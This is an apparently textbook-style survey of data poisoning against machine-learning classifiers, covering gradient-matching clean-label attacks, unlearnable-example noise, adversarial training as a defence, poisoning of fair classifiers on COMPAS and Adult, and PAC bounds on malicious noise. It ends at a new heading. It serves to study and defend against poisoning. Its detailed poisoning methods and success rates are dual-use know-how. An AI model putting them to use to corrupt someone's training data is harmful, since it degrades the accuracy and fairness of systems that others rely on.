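*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack on networks trained from scratch. Training on the target image with the attacker's desired, incorrect label would move the network's parameters in a direction given by the gradient. A clean-label attacker cannot add that mislabelled image to the training data, but can edit images that already have the desired label so that training on them moves the parameters in nearly the same direction.

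Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, and $g_p$ the summed gradient of the poisoned images with their correct labels. The program minimises

$$1 - \frac{\langle g_t, g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

which is zero when the two gradients point the same way. After each step it returns any pixel value that has moved too far to the nearest allowed value.

A small training step of size $\alpha$ along a gradient $g$ changes the attacker's loss by about $-\alpha\langle g_t, g\rangle$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss. If the inner product is positive, the step also makes the wrong label for the target more likely. Geiping and colleagues proved that the attacker's loss falls at every step if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. The program aligns them only at the parameters of one clean, already trained model, so nothing guarantees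 that they stay aligned during the victim's training. In an experiment, however, the alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, while it became negative on clean data.

Gradient matching is related to feature collision. In logistic regression, the gradient for a record with label 1 is its feature vector times a negative number, so aligning the gradients means making the sum of the poisoned vectors point in the target's direction. The same holds for the representations that enter a network's last layer. Gradient matching also aligns the gradients of the earlier layers, which probably explains why it works better than collision when those layers are retrained.

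The attacker in these tests knew the type of network but not its random starting point or the order of the training data. On CIFAR-10, editing 1% of the training images by up to 16 levels succeeded in 90% of trials against ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. Feature collision succeeded in about 1% of trials under the same conditions. On a benchmark with a limit of 8 levels, gradient matching succeeded in 45% of cases against ResNet-18 but 8% against VGG11, a different type of network. Designing the poison against six networks of three types raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%.

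The attack also worked on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs. Editing 0.05% of them by up to 8 levels succeeded 80% of the time against ResNet-18, and producing the poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues then uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, whose model they could not inspect. For this test, they changed 0.1% of the images by up to 32 levels. The intended wrong label was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs, but was the top prediction in only one.

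Developers often augment their data by randomly cropping, shifting or mirroring each image during training. Augmentation reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied similar random changes while designing the poison, the success rate rose to 91%.

Defences that look for outliers did little better than random guessing, because the poisoned images were distributed much like clean ones inside the network. Auto-encoder detectors learn to compress and rebuild normal records, then flag those they rebuild badly. *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that most such detectors miss poison that differs very slightly from real data. Geiping and colleagues had some success with differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence. But reducing the attack's success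 rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

### Unlearnable data

Much of the research on indiscriminate feature changes presents them as a way to protect data. Someone might add faint noise to photographs before posting them online, so that a company that collects them without permission cannot train a useful model on them. Huang and colleagues call the altered images unlearnable examples. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) call the data owner the defender and the company the attacker, but in a poisoning threat model the data owner is the attacker.

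Huang and colleagues add noise that makes each image easier to fit. Their program adjusts the noise $\delta_i$ and a model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the same loss:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le 8/255} \ell(\theta; x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

The attacker trains a model for a few steps, adjusts the noise added to the images, and repeats until the model makes almost no mistakes on the noisy images. Records that a model already fits well change its parameters little, so a network later trained on these images is likely to learn little about what they depict. The attacker can give each image its own noise or add one pattern to all the images in a class, in which case the pattern serves as a hidden cue to the label.

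Huang and colleagues altered every training image in CIFAR-10, a dataset on which random guessing is 10% accurate. ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell from about 95% to 20% when they added different noise to each image, and to 16% when they added shared patterns.

Noise that takes much less computation to generate can also work. Tao and colleagues added one random pattern per class, which took 0.1 minutes to generate and lowered accuracy to 10%. An earlier attack that solved the two-level poisoning problem more directly needed about five days of computation and lowered accuracy to 16%. Huang and colleagues found that their own noise worked throughout training, while random class patterns take effect only later, so a developer can avoid much of the damage from those patterns by stopping early.

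Liu and colleagues use a linear classifier to design the noise. The noise makes the original image less informative to that classifier and adds a pattern that the classifier can use to predict the label. Generating the noise for CIFAR-10 took less than a minute on a graphics processor, compared with more than 15 hours for one earlier method, and the noise lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 92% to 13%. They also found that networks trained on several kinds of unlearnable data behave more like linear models, and they suggest that the noise works because a network can learn a simple linear cue more easily than an image's content.

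Tao and colleagues studied a simple model in which tiny changes to features can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy. Each record has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, one strong feature with mean $y$, and many weak features with mean $0.01y$. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features, the best classifier is right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for the strong feature alone. If the attacker moves each weak feature against the label by 0.02, a fiftieth of its standard deviation, the weak features' means become $-0.01y$. The best classifier for the altered data then gives the weak features negative weights, and it is right only 50% of the time on clean data.

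### When only part of the data changes

The noise loses most of its effect if the training set also contains clean images. Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with individual noise, using a model trained only on the clean images for comparison.

| Share of images altered | Accuracy, altered and clean images together | Accuracy, clean images alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
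| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | none left |

Accuracy was still 87% when 80% of the images were altered. The clean images do not contain the hidden cue, so the network has to learn their content to fit them, which it can then use on clean test images. The altered images helped a little, since accuracy was always higher with them than without them. Liu and colleagues also conclude that altering part of a dataset cannot substantially reduce accuracy.

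*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a different result for another kind of alteration. A model trained on the clean half of a dataset reached 91.2% accuracy, but adding unlearnable examples reduced it to 69.7%. As the title indicates, the method aims to raise the Bayes error, the error that even the best possible classifier would make. Such data may contradict the clean records instead of just offering an easier cue. Liu and colleagues' finding may therefore apply to noise that creates shortcuts, but not to every small feature change.

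An attacker who alters every training image of one class can reduce the model's accuracy on that class. When Huang and colleagues altered only the birds in CIFAR-10, the model misclassified most clean birds and did about as well as before on other classes. They also altered the photographs of 50 people in a face dataset with 10,525 others. The trained model recognised those 50 people in 16% of their clean photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else.

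This only partly protected the 50 people. The model could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same person from this group, because it had learned from everyone else's pictures how to compare faces. It lost this ability only when Huang and colleagues altered the whole training set.

### Adversarial training as a defence

Adversarial training was designed to protect trained models from attackers who slightly alter an input to cause a mistake. For each training record, it searches within a radius $\epsilon$ for the change that raises the loss most, then trains the model on the changed record. Tao and colleagues proved that this also limits the harm from small changes to correctly labelled training data.

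The proof rests on a simple observation. If the attacker moved a clean record $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ to produce $\tilde{x}$, then $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon$ of $\tilde{x}$. The search around the altered record therefore covers the clean one, and

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) \le \max_{d(x', \tilde{x}) \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta; x', y)$$

Averaging over all records shows that the model's loss on clean data cannot exceed its worst-case loss on the altered data. This bound holds however many records the attacker changed, and the learner can try to reduce the worst-case loss without seeing the clean records.

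The result holds only if the labels are correct and the search radius is at least as large as the attacker's. It is useful only if training can make the worst-case loss small, which is harder with a larger radius. Unlike a certificate, the result does not guarantee any particular prediction.

In the example with 10,000 weak features, adversarial training with a radius of 0.02 makes the classifier ignore them, because changes of that size could reverse what each one indicates. Accuracy on clean data rises from 50% to 84%, but not back to 92%, because the weak features carried real information.

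Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a limit of 8/255. The table shows accuracy on clean test images after training on unaltered data and on data altered by each of three attacks. FAT is a variant of adversarial training that starts with easier changes.

| Training method | Unaltered data | Earlier two-level attack | Noise pointing to a wrong class | Random pattern per class |
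|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 15.8% | 15.7% | 10.1% |
| Ordinary, with random noise added | 94.3% | 17.1% | 17.3% | 27.6% |
| Adversarial | 85.2% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 84.6% |
| Adversarial (FAT) | 87.4% | 85.5% | 86.1% | 87.8% |

Adversarial training recovered most of the lost accuracy, while random noise hardly helped. But if the data were clean, standard adversarial training would reduce accuracy by 9.4 percentage points and FAT by 7.2. Tao and colleagues also say that adversarial training may widen differences in accuracy between groups, which would be a serious drawback for a bank that must treat its applicants alike.

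The learner rarely knows the attacker's radius. In another test, Tao and colleagues let the attacker move each image by a Euclidean distance of 0.5. The best radius for the learner was about 0.4 against some attacks, 0.25 against others, and 0.1 against random class patterns. A learner can therefore do well with a smaller radius than the proof requires, but without the proof's guarantee.

Attackers can also design noise to withstand adversarial training. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) describes noise that keeps the loss low even after the learner's program changes each image to raise the loss as much as it can. According to Zhang and colleagues, this attack needs a larger radius than the learner uses and weakens as the learner's radius approaches the attacker's. Their own sticker attack changes only a few pixels of each image but can change them by any amount. Such changes lie outside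 the range that the learner searches, so the inequality above does not cover them. The sticker is visible, but it is partly meant to signal that nobody has permission to collect the image.

Zhang and colleagues adapted gradient matching in a similar way. Poison designed against an ordinary model fails against adversarial training, so they designed theirs against an adversarially trained model. The attacker again needs a larger radius than the learner to change the prediction for an unaltered target.

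### Augmentation and pretrained models

Some ordinary training practices weaken unlearnable data without lowering accuracy as adversarial training does. Huang and colleagues tried four kinds of augmentation against their noise, and the best brought accuracy back to only 58.5%. In 2026, Liu and colleagues found that converting images to greyscale during training raised accuracy on the same type of noise to 89.2%, about the same as training on clean data with greyscale (88.8%). The noise seems to have depended on colour. Greyscale brought accuracy back to 69.4% against the noise designed to withstand adversarial training.

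An attacker can prepare for augmentation by simulating it, as with gradient matching. *ARMOR* (2025) does this for unlearnable data. In one test, the attacker altered two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and the learner used augmentation. Accuracy on the altered classes was 50.8% with error-minimising noise and 28.7% with ARMOR. Accuracy on the other classes was about 93% in both cases. Liu and colleagues report that their linear method also remains effective under a range of augmentations.

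Pretraining is a greater problem for methods that add hidden cues, since many developers now start from a pretrained network. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) retrained all layers of ImageNet-pretrained networks on unlearnable data. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 on clean test images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

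| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.1% | 55.7% | 91.0% |
| Error-minimising noise | 61.8% | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| Noise designed against adversarial training | 74.5% | 55.2% | 76.5% |
| BAIT | 14.4% | 20.8% | 14.4% |

On CIFAR-100, neither of the older kinds of noise had much effect. A pretrained network can already detect shapes and textures that help predict the label, so it relies less on the hidden cue. When Li and colleagues replaced more and more of the pretrained layers with random ones, accuracy fell steadily. Error-minimising noise did much more damage on SVHN, perhaps because features learned from ordinary photographs are less useful for reading digits.

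The effect also depends on the network. One earlier method reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 23% with ResNet-18 but only to 71% with the larger ResNet-50. All these networks are tiny compared with the largest current models, so we can infer little about those models from these results.

Li and colleagues designed BAIT to produce noise specifically for use against pretrained networks. It repeatedly trains a pretrained model on noisy images with their correct labels, then adjusts the noise so that the pattern for one class makes the model assign that class to images of another. If the "ship" pattern makes the model classify a picture of a dog as a ship, the pattern is a stronger cue than the picture's content. In the main comparison, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 14% and 22% for all four types of network.

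Someone who protects photographs this way must choose the noise before posting them and cannot alter copies a company has already collected. The company, however, can wait for a better pretrained model or try another kind of augmentation.

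## Which attack does most damage on the same data?

The experiments described so far used different datasets, models and budgets, so their results cannot be used to rank the three attackers. Chang et al. and Van et al. each tested several attackers against the same learner, with the same clean records and budget. Both studied fair classifiers, which an attack can make less accurate or less fair.

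### Equalized odds and the fairness gap

Equalized odds is a definition of fairness that compares error rates. Among applicants whose true label is approval, the bank's classifier should wrongly refuse the same share in each group. Among those whose true label is refusal, it should wrongly approve the same share in each group. The fairness gap measures how far a classifier $f$ falls short of this:

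$$\Delta = \max_{y\in\{0,1\}} \Big|\Pr[f(X)\ne y \mid S=0, Y=y] - \Pr[f(X)\ne y \mid S=1, Y=y]\Big|$$

Here $S$ is the applicant's group. Suppose the classifier wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants in one group and 25% in the other, and wrongly approves 5% and 8% of bad ones. The differences are 0.15 and 0.03, so the fairness gap is 0.15.

A fair learner searches for the most accurate classifier whose gap is at most some limit $\delta$. It measures the gap only on its training data, so the gap on new cases may be larger. Both research groups tested two such learners. The reductions approach solves a series of ordinary classification problems that weight some errors more heavily than others, and adjusts those weights until the training gap is within $\delta$. Post-processing trains an ordinary classifier and then randomly changes some of its predictions, with probabilities that depend on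 the person's group and the predicted label. It aims for a training gap of exactly zero.

### How real records can do harm

Under a fairness constraint, records from a small group have more influence on the classifier. Suppose the bank's training data contain 500 approved applicants from a large group and 50 from a small one, and the classifier gets all of them right. An attacker adds 50 real approvals from the small group whose finances look like those of refused applicants. An ordinary learner would probably not fit them, because doing so would cause errors elsewhere. The classifier would then get 50 of the small group's 100 approvals wrong and none of the large group's 500.

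A learner that must keep the two groups' error rates within 0.1 of each other can do so in two ways. It could fit the poisoned records, but it would then also have to approve refused applicants who resemble them. Or it could wrongly refuse 40% of the large group's approved applicants, which would cause 200 errors, four for every record the attacker added. A real learner would use whichever mixture of the two causes the fewest errors.

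If the learner chose the second option, the classifier would satisfy the constraint on the poisoned training data but not on clean applicants. It would refuse 40% of good applicants from the large group and none from the small group, so its fairness gap would be 0.4.

### Sampling and flipping on COMPAS

Chang and colleagues tested this on 5,278 records from COMPAS, with race as the group and reoffending as the outcome to predict. Logistic regression trained on all the records was only 66.6% accurate, compared with 53% for always predicting the more common label. To make the effect of poisoning easier to see, they trained a support vector machine on the whole dataset and set aside the 40% of records it fitted worst, which they call hard examples. They divided the rest into a clean set of 2,111 records, a test set of 528 and an attack pool, and added all 2,112 hard examples to the pool, bringing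 it to 2,639 records. A model trained on the clean set was about 94% accurate on the test set.

The attacker added 211 poisoned records, equal to 10% of the clean set, using two versions of the online selection algorithm. One version scores each candidate by its loss alone. The other also counts the fairness gap that would result if the whole budget were spent on copies of that candidate. The table shows averages over 100 runs. The fair learner is the reductions approach with an allowed training gap of 0.01.

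| Poison | Accuracy, ordinary learner | Accuracy, fair learner | Test gap, ordinary learner | Test gap, fair learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 93.5% | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Random pool records | 94.3% | 89.2% | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Random pool records, labels flipped | 94.0% | 90.8% | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Sampling, by loss | 87.6% | 78.0% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Sampling, by loss and gap | not tested | 73.1% | not tested | 0.37 |
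| Flipping, by loss | 84.8% | 73.3% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Flipping, by loss and gap | not tested | 71.0% | not tested | 0.39 |

Choosing real records alone lowered the fair learner's accuracy by 20 points and raised its test gap from 0.06 to 0.37. That gap was larger than the ordinary learner's, whether or not the ordinary learner's data was poisoned. Label flipping did slightly more damage, with a gap of 0.39 and an accuracy of 71.0%. The two-point difference in accuracy is probably real, because there were 100 runs and the results varied by about three points from run to run. The 0.02 difference in the gap is less certain.

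Most of the damaging records came from the smallest subgroup, the less common label in the smaller racial group. It makes up 7.2% of the clean set, or about 152 records. If the attacker adds all 211 allowed records there, more than half of that subgroup's training records are poison. Chang and colleagues also found that the attack reduced the fair learner's accuracy more on the larger group, as in the bank example, while the ordinary learner lost more accuracy on the smaller group.

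The ordinary learner largely ignored its poisoned records, classifying almost none of them as labelled. The fair learner classified about 20% as labelled when the poison equalled 10% of the clean set, and almost 40% when it equalled 20%. As the fair learner fitted more of the poison, its accuracy on the clean training records fell.

The flipper's larger feasible set did not always lead to a larger gap. When the program selected records by loss alone, flipping raised the fair learner's test gap to only 0.19, while sampling raised it to 0.30. The flipper could have matched that gap by submitting the sampler's records, but the program was maximising loss, not the gap. Flipping did lower accuracy further, from 78.0% to 73.3%.

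### The pool matters as much as the attack

The results were quite different on Adult, the census dataset, with gender as the group and 50 runs. With the same limit of 0.01 on the training gap, the best sampling attack lowered accuracy from 93.8% on clean data to 91.7%, while flipping the labels of randomly chosen records lowered it to 89.2%. Random flips lowered accuracy more than any sampling attack did for all four learners that Chang and colleagues tried on Adult. They write that their sampling attacks did better than random flips, which is true on COMPAS but not on Adult.

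The difference probably comes from the pools. Hard examples make up 80% of the COMPAS pool but only about 18% of the Adult pool. Even records drawn at random from the pool lower the fair learner's accuracy by 4.3 points on COMPAS, compared with 0.1 points on Adult. The COMPAS drop would not happen if the pool resembled the clean set.

Label flipping also does less damage when the data contains many hard examples. A model trained on all of COMPAS misclassifies about a third of the records, so most of the 40% it fits worst have labels that differ from its predictions. Flipping such a label makes it match the prediction, which turns a harmful record into a harmless one. This would explain why random flips did less damage than random unaltered records on COMPAS but much more on Adult, where most pool records fit well before their labels are flipped.

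The sampling attacker on Adult also ran out of useful records. The written algorithm allows reuse, but the program used in these experiments selected each record at most once. High-income women, the smallest subgroup, make up 4.4% of the Adult pool. That is about 1,180 records, or 7.7% of the clean set, so an attacker with a 10% budget has to take the rest from other subgroups. Chang and colleagues found that these other records did little further harm to accuracy.

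The strongest flipping attack on Adult lowered the fair learner's accuracy to 80.9%, about what a classifier would achieve by predicting a low income for everyone. The learner's average fairness gap on the test set was only 0.09, compared with 0.24 under random flips. A classifier that gives everyone the same label satisfies equalized odds because its true and false positive rates are the same in both groups. An attack that pushes a fair learner far enough toward constant predictions can therefore remove most of its predictive value and still leave a small fairness gap.

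### Three attackers against one learner

Chang and colleagues expected that an attacker who could also change features would do more damage, but left testing this for later work. Van and colleagues added feature modification to the comparison. They trained a support vector machine on COMPAS, using clean, pool and test sets of the same sizes as before, again with 2,112 hard examples in the pool. They averaged each result over five runs.

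Their program scores each candidate by a weighted sum:

$$\alpha\,\ell(\theta; x, y) + (1-\alpha)\,\gamma\,\Delta\big(\theta,\, D_c \cup D_p \cup \{(x,y)\}\big)$$

The first term is the record's loss, and the second is the fairness gap on the combined set of clean data, the poison selected so far and the new record. The constant $\gamma$ puts the two terms on the same scale. At $\alpha = 1$ the program uses only the loss, a proxy for accuracy, and at $\alpha = 0$ it uses only the fairness gap.

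The next table shows accuracy, then the fairness gap on test data, when the poison is 10% of the clean set's size and the reductions approach allows a training gap of 0.12. Without poisoning, accuracy was 95.0% and the test gap was 0.108.

| α | Sampling | Label flipping | Feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.3%, 0.126 | 84.7%, 0.120 | 90.8%, 0.195 |
| 0.2 | 84.3%, 0.112 | 84.3%, 0.107 | 81.1%, 0.102 |
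| 0.5 | 82.4%, 0.110 | 81.8%, 0.101 | 79.3%, 0.079 |
| 0.8 | 82.0%, 0.101 | 80.4%, 0.093 | 79.1%, 0.082 |
| 1 | 81.1%, 0.083 | 80.3%, 0.088 | 82.8%, 0.063 |

These values come from the paper's table. One passage of the text gives the accuracy under sampling at $\alpha = 0$ as 81.1% and compares that figure with simpler attacks, but the table gives 85.3% for $\alpha = 0$ and 81.1% for $\alpha = 1$. The mistake overstates the advantage over adding random pool records at $\alpha = 0$ as 12.5 points, when it is 8.3.

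Van and colleagues conclude that flipping and feature modification are more powerful than sampling, for both accuracy and fairness. The table only partly supports this. Feature modification lowers accuracy most at the three middle values of $\alpha$ but least at 0 and 1. Flipping lowers accuracy by at most 1.6 points more than sampling does, and by the same amount at one value of $\alpha$. It also causes a smaller fairness gap than sampling at every value except $\alpha = 1$. Feature modification produces by far the largest gap when the program targets only fairness, but the smallest at every other setting.

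Oddly, the feature modifier did less damage at $\alpha = 1$, when it targeted only accuracy, than when it gave accuracy a weight of just 0.2. The model was left 82.8% accurate in the first case and 81.1% accurate in the second. A candidate's loss under the running model is evidently an imperfect guide to how much damage the candidate will do.

Several attacks made the classifier fairer. At $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 1$, all three attacks left a smaller test gap than the clean data did. No single attack is therefore the most damaging in this experiment, because one that reduces accuracy more may cause less unfairness.

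The results were similar for demographic parity, which requires the classifier to give both groups positive predictions at the same rate. With a limit of 0.12, clean accuracy was 88.7%. At $\alpha = 0.8$, sampling lowered it to 84.5%, flipping to 83.8% and feature modification to 82.6%. At $\alpha = 1$, accuracy was 82.9% under sampling, 83.1% under flipping and 85.3% under feature modification, so sampling did the most damage and feature modification the least.

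### The ranking also changes with the budget

Van and colleagues repeated the equalized-odds test with four budgets, a limit of 0.07 on the training gap and $\alpha = 0.8$. Clean accuracy at that limit was 94.9%.

| Ratio of poison to clean set | Records added | Sampling | Label flipping | Feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 53 | 88.2% | 86.7% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 106 | 82.1% | 82.4% | 83.9% |
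| 10% | 211 | 80.9% | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| 15% | 317 | 79.9% | 79.4% | 77.7% |

Feature modification did the least damage at the two smaller budgets and the most at the two larger ones. Label flipping did the most damage with 53 records and adversarial sampling with 106, though only by 0.3 points.

Some of these changes in ranking may be due to chance. The test set has 528 records, so a difference of 1.6 points in accuracy amounts to about eight people. Van and colleagues do not report how much their five runs varied. In similar experiments by Chang and colleagues, the accuracy of attacked fair models typically varied by one to three points between runs. If the variation was two points here, the difference between two averages of five independent runs would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. Most of the differences between flipping and sampling are smaller than that. The comparison would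 be more precise if both attackers faced the same five random splits.

The significance tests do not show which of the three attacks does the most damage, because none of them compares the three with one another. The tests compare each attack with simpler or older ones, such as random flips, and 39 of the 42 p-values are below 0.01. This is good evidence that an optimised attack does more damage than a random one.

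### Why the larger set did not always win

An attacker with more options can always do at least as much damage, if the search finds the best ones. These experiments differ from that ideal in several ways.

The stronger attackers had only a small part of their extra options. Van and colleagues flipped 15% of the pool's labels at random, or about 396 records. If these records had the same mix as the pool, about 317 were hard examples, most of which flipping made harmless, and only about 79 were ordinary records that flipping made harmful. Nearly 1,800 hard examples kept their original labels. The flipper and the sampler were therefore choosing from much the same useful records, so one would expect similar results. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, the flipper could flip any label in the pool and had a clearer advantage in accuracy.

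The feature modifier's options were also random, with one bit flipped per record. The program did not search for the feature whose change would do the most harm. Group membership is a binary feature, so some flips may have moved a person from one group to the other. That could help explain the large fairness gap at $\alpha = 0$, but the paper does not specify whether the random choice excluded group membership.

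The search method also affects the damage. It chooses one record at a time and never revises its choices, so it can do worse when it has more records to choose from. In the earlier example, the pool contained borrowers with between one and nine late payments, and the program chose a 9 and a 1, which cancelled out. If nobody in the pool had fewer than five late payments, the same program would have chosen two 9s and moved the bank's estimate from 5 to 5.67.

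Van and colleagues also ran the influence, KKT and min-max attacks, in which the attacker controls both labels and features. Against the reductions approach with a limit of 0.12, these left accuracy at 85.0%, 89.0% and 89.1%. Choosing real records did more damage than all three at every value of $\alpha$ except 0, where it did 0.3 points less damage than the influence attack. The three attacks were designed for learners without a fairness constraint, so the optimization problems they solve don't match this learner.

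Against post-processing, which starts from an ordinary classifier, the influence attack lowered accuracy from 87.7% to 65.3% and min-max lowered it to 67.8%. Feature modification, the strongest of the three new attacks, lowered it to 68.8%. The crafted attacks may have worked better here because the model they attacked was closer to the one they assumed. At the 10% budget, the crafted attacks took between 19 and 92 minutes to generate the poisoned data, while the three new attacks took 9 to 17 seconds each.

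Many of the hard examples resemble nothing in the clean or test set, which affects the whole comparison. A real insider choosing among ordinary loan applications would have a pool more like the clean data, with far fewer misfits, so sampling would probably be much weaker, as it was on Adult. Flipping depends less on misfits in the pool, because the attacker can turn any well-fitted record into one by changing its label.

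### Changing labels alone or features as well

Koh and colleagues compared label flipping with attacks that choose both labels and features. They adapted alfa, the flipping attack on support vector machines, so that it adds flipped records instead of altering existing ones, and required every added record to pass the defender's filter. The attacker drew these records from the test set. This favoured the attacker, because adding a test email with the wrong label should make the model more likely to misclassify that email.

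On the Enron spam data, label flipping with poison equal to 3% of the clean set raised test error by 2 percentage points, from about 3% to 5%. The three crafted attacks raised it by 15 to 20 points with the same budget, even though they faced the most effective of five filters and label flipping faced only the sphere filter. Koh and colleagues conclude that an attacker who controls only labels has little power compared with one who also controls features.

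This differs from the one-feature bank example, where flipped records did as much damage as crafted ones. With a single feature, the most extreme refused application is also where a false approval does the most damage. An email has many word counts, so an attacker who crafts an email can move it as far as the sphere filter allows in a single harmful direction, while one who flips labels can only use existing emails.

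The experiment tested one flipping algorithm on one dataset with a small budget, and the filter removed some of the attacker's options, so the result doesn't show that flipping is weak in general. The flipping attacks by Xiao and colleagues did far more damage, though with a larger budget, on other data and without a filter. The experiment also didn't measure the effect of feature modification with true labels, because the attacker could choose both features and labels in the crafted attacks.

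### Labels that match the group

A more recent attack on fairness combines real features with chosen labels. Chan and Tong try to make a classifier predict the outcome from group membership alone, so that it approves everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other. The fairness gap is then 1, the maximum.

They prove that this always works, given enough poison, against naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each feature as independent once the label is known. For a person in group $s$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_K$, naive Bayes chooses the label $y$ with the higher score:

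$$\Pr[Y=y]\;\Pr[S=s \mid Y=y]\;\prod_{i=1}^{K}\Pr[X_i=x_i \mid Y=y]$$

The attacker adds records whose label equals their group and keeps the two labels equally common, so the first factor is the same for both. As the attacker adds more records, almost everyone with either label belongs to the matching group. For a person in group 1, the second factor therefore approaches 1 under label 1 and 0 under label 0. If the attacker draws the features at random, the third factor is the same for both labels, and group membership decides the prediction.

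With an unlimited budget, a sampling attacker could do the same without changing any labels. The pool usually contains some real records whose label already matches their group, and adding enough copies of them has the same effect on the second factor. The third factor still differs between the labels, but by a bounded amount, provided every feature value occurs in both sets of copied records. Controlling labels helps when the budget is limited, because the attacker can also use records that contradict the intended pattern.

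The practical version of the attack uses its substitute model to find such records. Chan and Tong tested it on three datasets with gender as the group, and compared it with anchoring attacks, which add many copies of selected records with their labels flipped. In the main comparison, the attacker added as many records as the clean set contained. On COMPAS with logistic regression, the new attack raised the fairness gap by 0.77 and lowered accuracy by 28 points. The most damaging anchoring attack raised the gap by 0.67 and lowered accuracy by 13 points. With a decision tree, the new attack raised the gap by 0.78, while the anchoring attacks slightly reduced it.

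Such a large budget makes these results hard to compare with those of the other fairness experiments, which used 10%. The attack is also easy to notice in some cases, since accuracy on COMPAS fell by 42 points with one type of naive Bayes. Both the new attack and the anchoring attacks rely on changed labels, so the comparison does not measure how much label control adds to sampling.

Chan and Tong tested whether inventing features helps the attacker. They ran their attack with real feature vectors and again with each feature drawn at random from its possible values. In both cases, they set the label to match the group. Real features led to much greater unfairness, with similar or higher error. They argue that this is because real records resemble the people the model will later classify, so changing the model's predictions for those records affects more of its later decisions. An attacker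 who can invent any features could also submit real ones, but choosing values at random rarely produces them.

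## How much corruption can any learner withstand?

A stronger attack or a better learner could overturn any of these experimental rankings. Learning theorists ask, more generally, what error rate the best possible learner can guarantee against the strongest attacker of a given kind.

Their usual framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Suppose a true rule decides which loan applications deserve approval. The bank doesn't know the rule, only that it belongs to some class, such as all weighted scores with a cutoff. It trains on random applications that carry the true rule's labels. A learner succeeds if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its classifier errs on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new applicants. It must do so for every rule in the class and every distribution of applicants. (Here $\varepsilon$ is an error rate, not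 a poisoning budget.)

Without an attacker, the bank can keep lowering its error by collecting more data. If it picks any rule in the class that fits all $m$ training records, its error falls roughly as $d/m$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of records that its rules can label in every possible way. For weighted scores on ten features, $d$ is 11. An attacker can keep the error above a certain level no matter how much data the bank collects.

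### Malicious noise: arbitrary records in random places

In the malicious noise model, each training record is genuine with probability $1-\eta$. Otherwise, the attacker can supply any features and label. The attacker can't choose which records to replace, so the model is close to an additive attack in which crafted points make up a share $\eta$ of the training set.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, give this attacker unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the true rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state. They prove that a learner can guarantee an error of $\varepsilon$ only if

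$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \varepsilon > \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

A bank that wants 90% accuracy therefore needs a noise rate below 9.1%. At a noise rate of 10%, the error floor is 11.1%. The theorem requires only that the class contain two rules that each approve at least one applicant the other refuses, and that agree on at least one approval and one refusal.

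The proof shows that an attacker can make two different rules fit the training data equally well. Suppose the rules differ only on applicants with one profile, who make up a ninth of all applicants. The first rule approves them and the second refuses them. In a training set of 1,000 records with 10% noise, about 900 are genuine, and about 100 of those have the contested profile. If the first rule is true, those 100 are approvals, and the attacker submits 100 refusals with the same profile. If the second is true, they are refusals, and the attacker submits 100 approvals. The bank sees 100 approvals and 100 refusals in both cases, so whichever rule it picks will be wrong on 11.1% of applicants in one of them. Increasing the training set to a million records would not help, because the split would still be even.

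Kearns and Li's version is slightly more complex because their learner requests approved and refused examples separately and must do well on both. It uses four kinds of record, but the attacker balances the evidence in the same way.

For additive attacks, the floor equals the ratio of poison to clean records. At a ratio of 10%, the floor is 10%, although poison makes up 9.1% of the total.

Learners can come close to this floor. Kearns and Li show that a rule that nearly minimises disagreements with a large enough training set has error below $\varepsilon$ whenever $\eta < \varepsilon/4$, and later work closed the gap. But the data required grows sharply near the threshold. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, minimising disagreements can require on the order of $d\varepsilon/\Delta^2$ records, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the noise rate and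 the threshold, so halving that distance quadruples the requirement.

A learner that sees examples from only one class can tolerate far less corruption. Suppose the true rule approves anyone who meets every condition on a list drawn from $n$ yes-or-no features, and the learner sees only approved applications. Kearns and Li prove that the learner can tolerate only noise rates below $\varepsilon/(n-1)$. With 21 features and a target error of 10%, that limit is 0.5%.

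### Nasty noise and label flips

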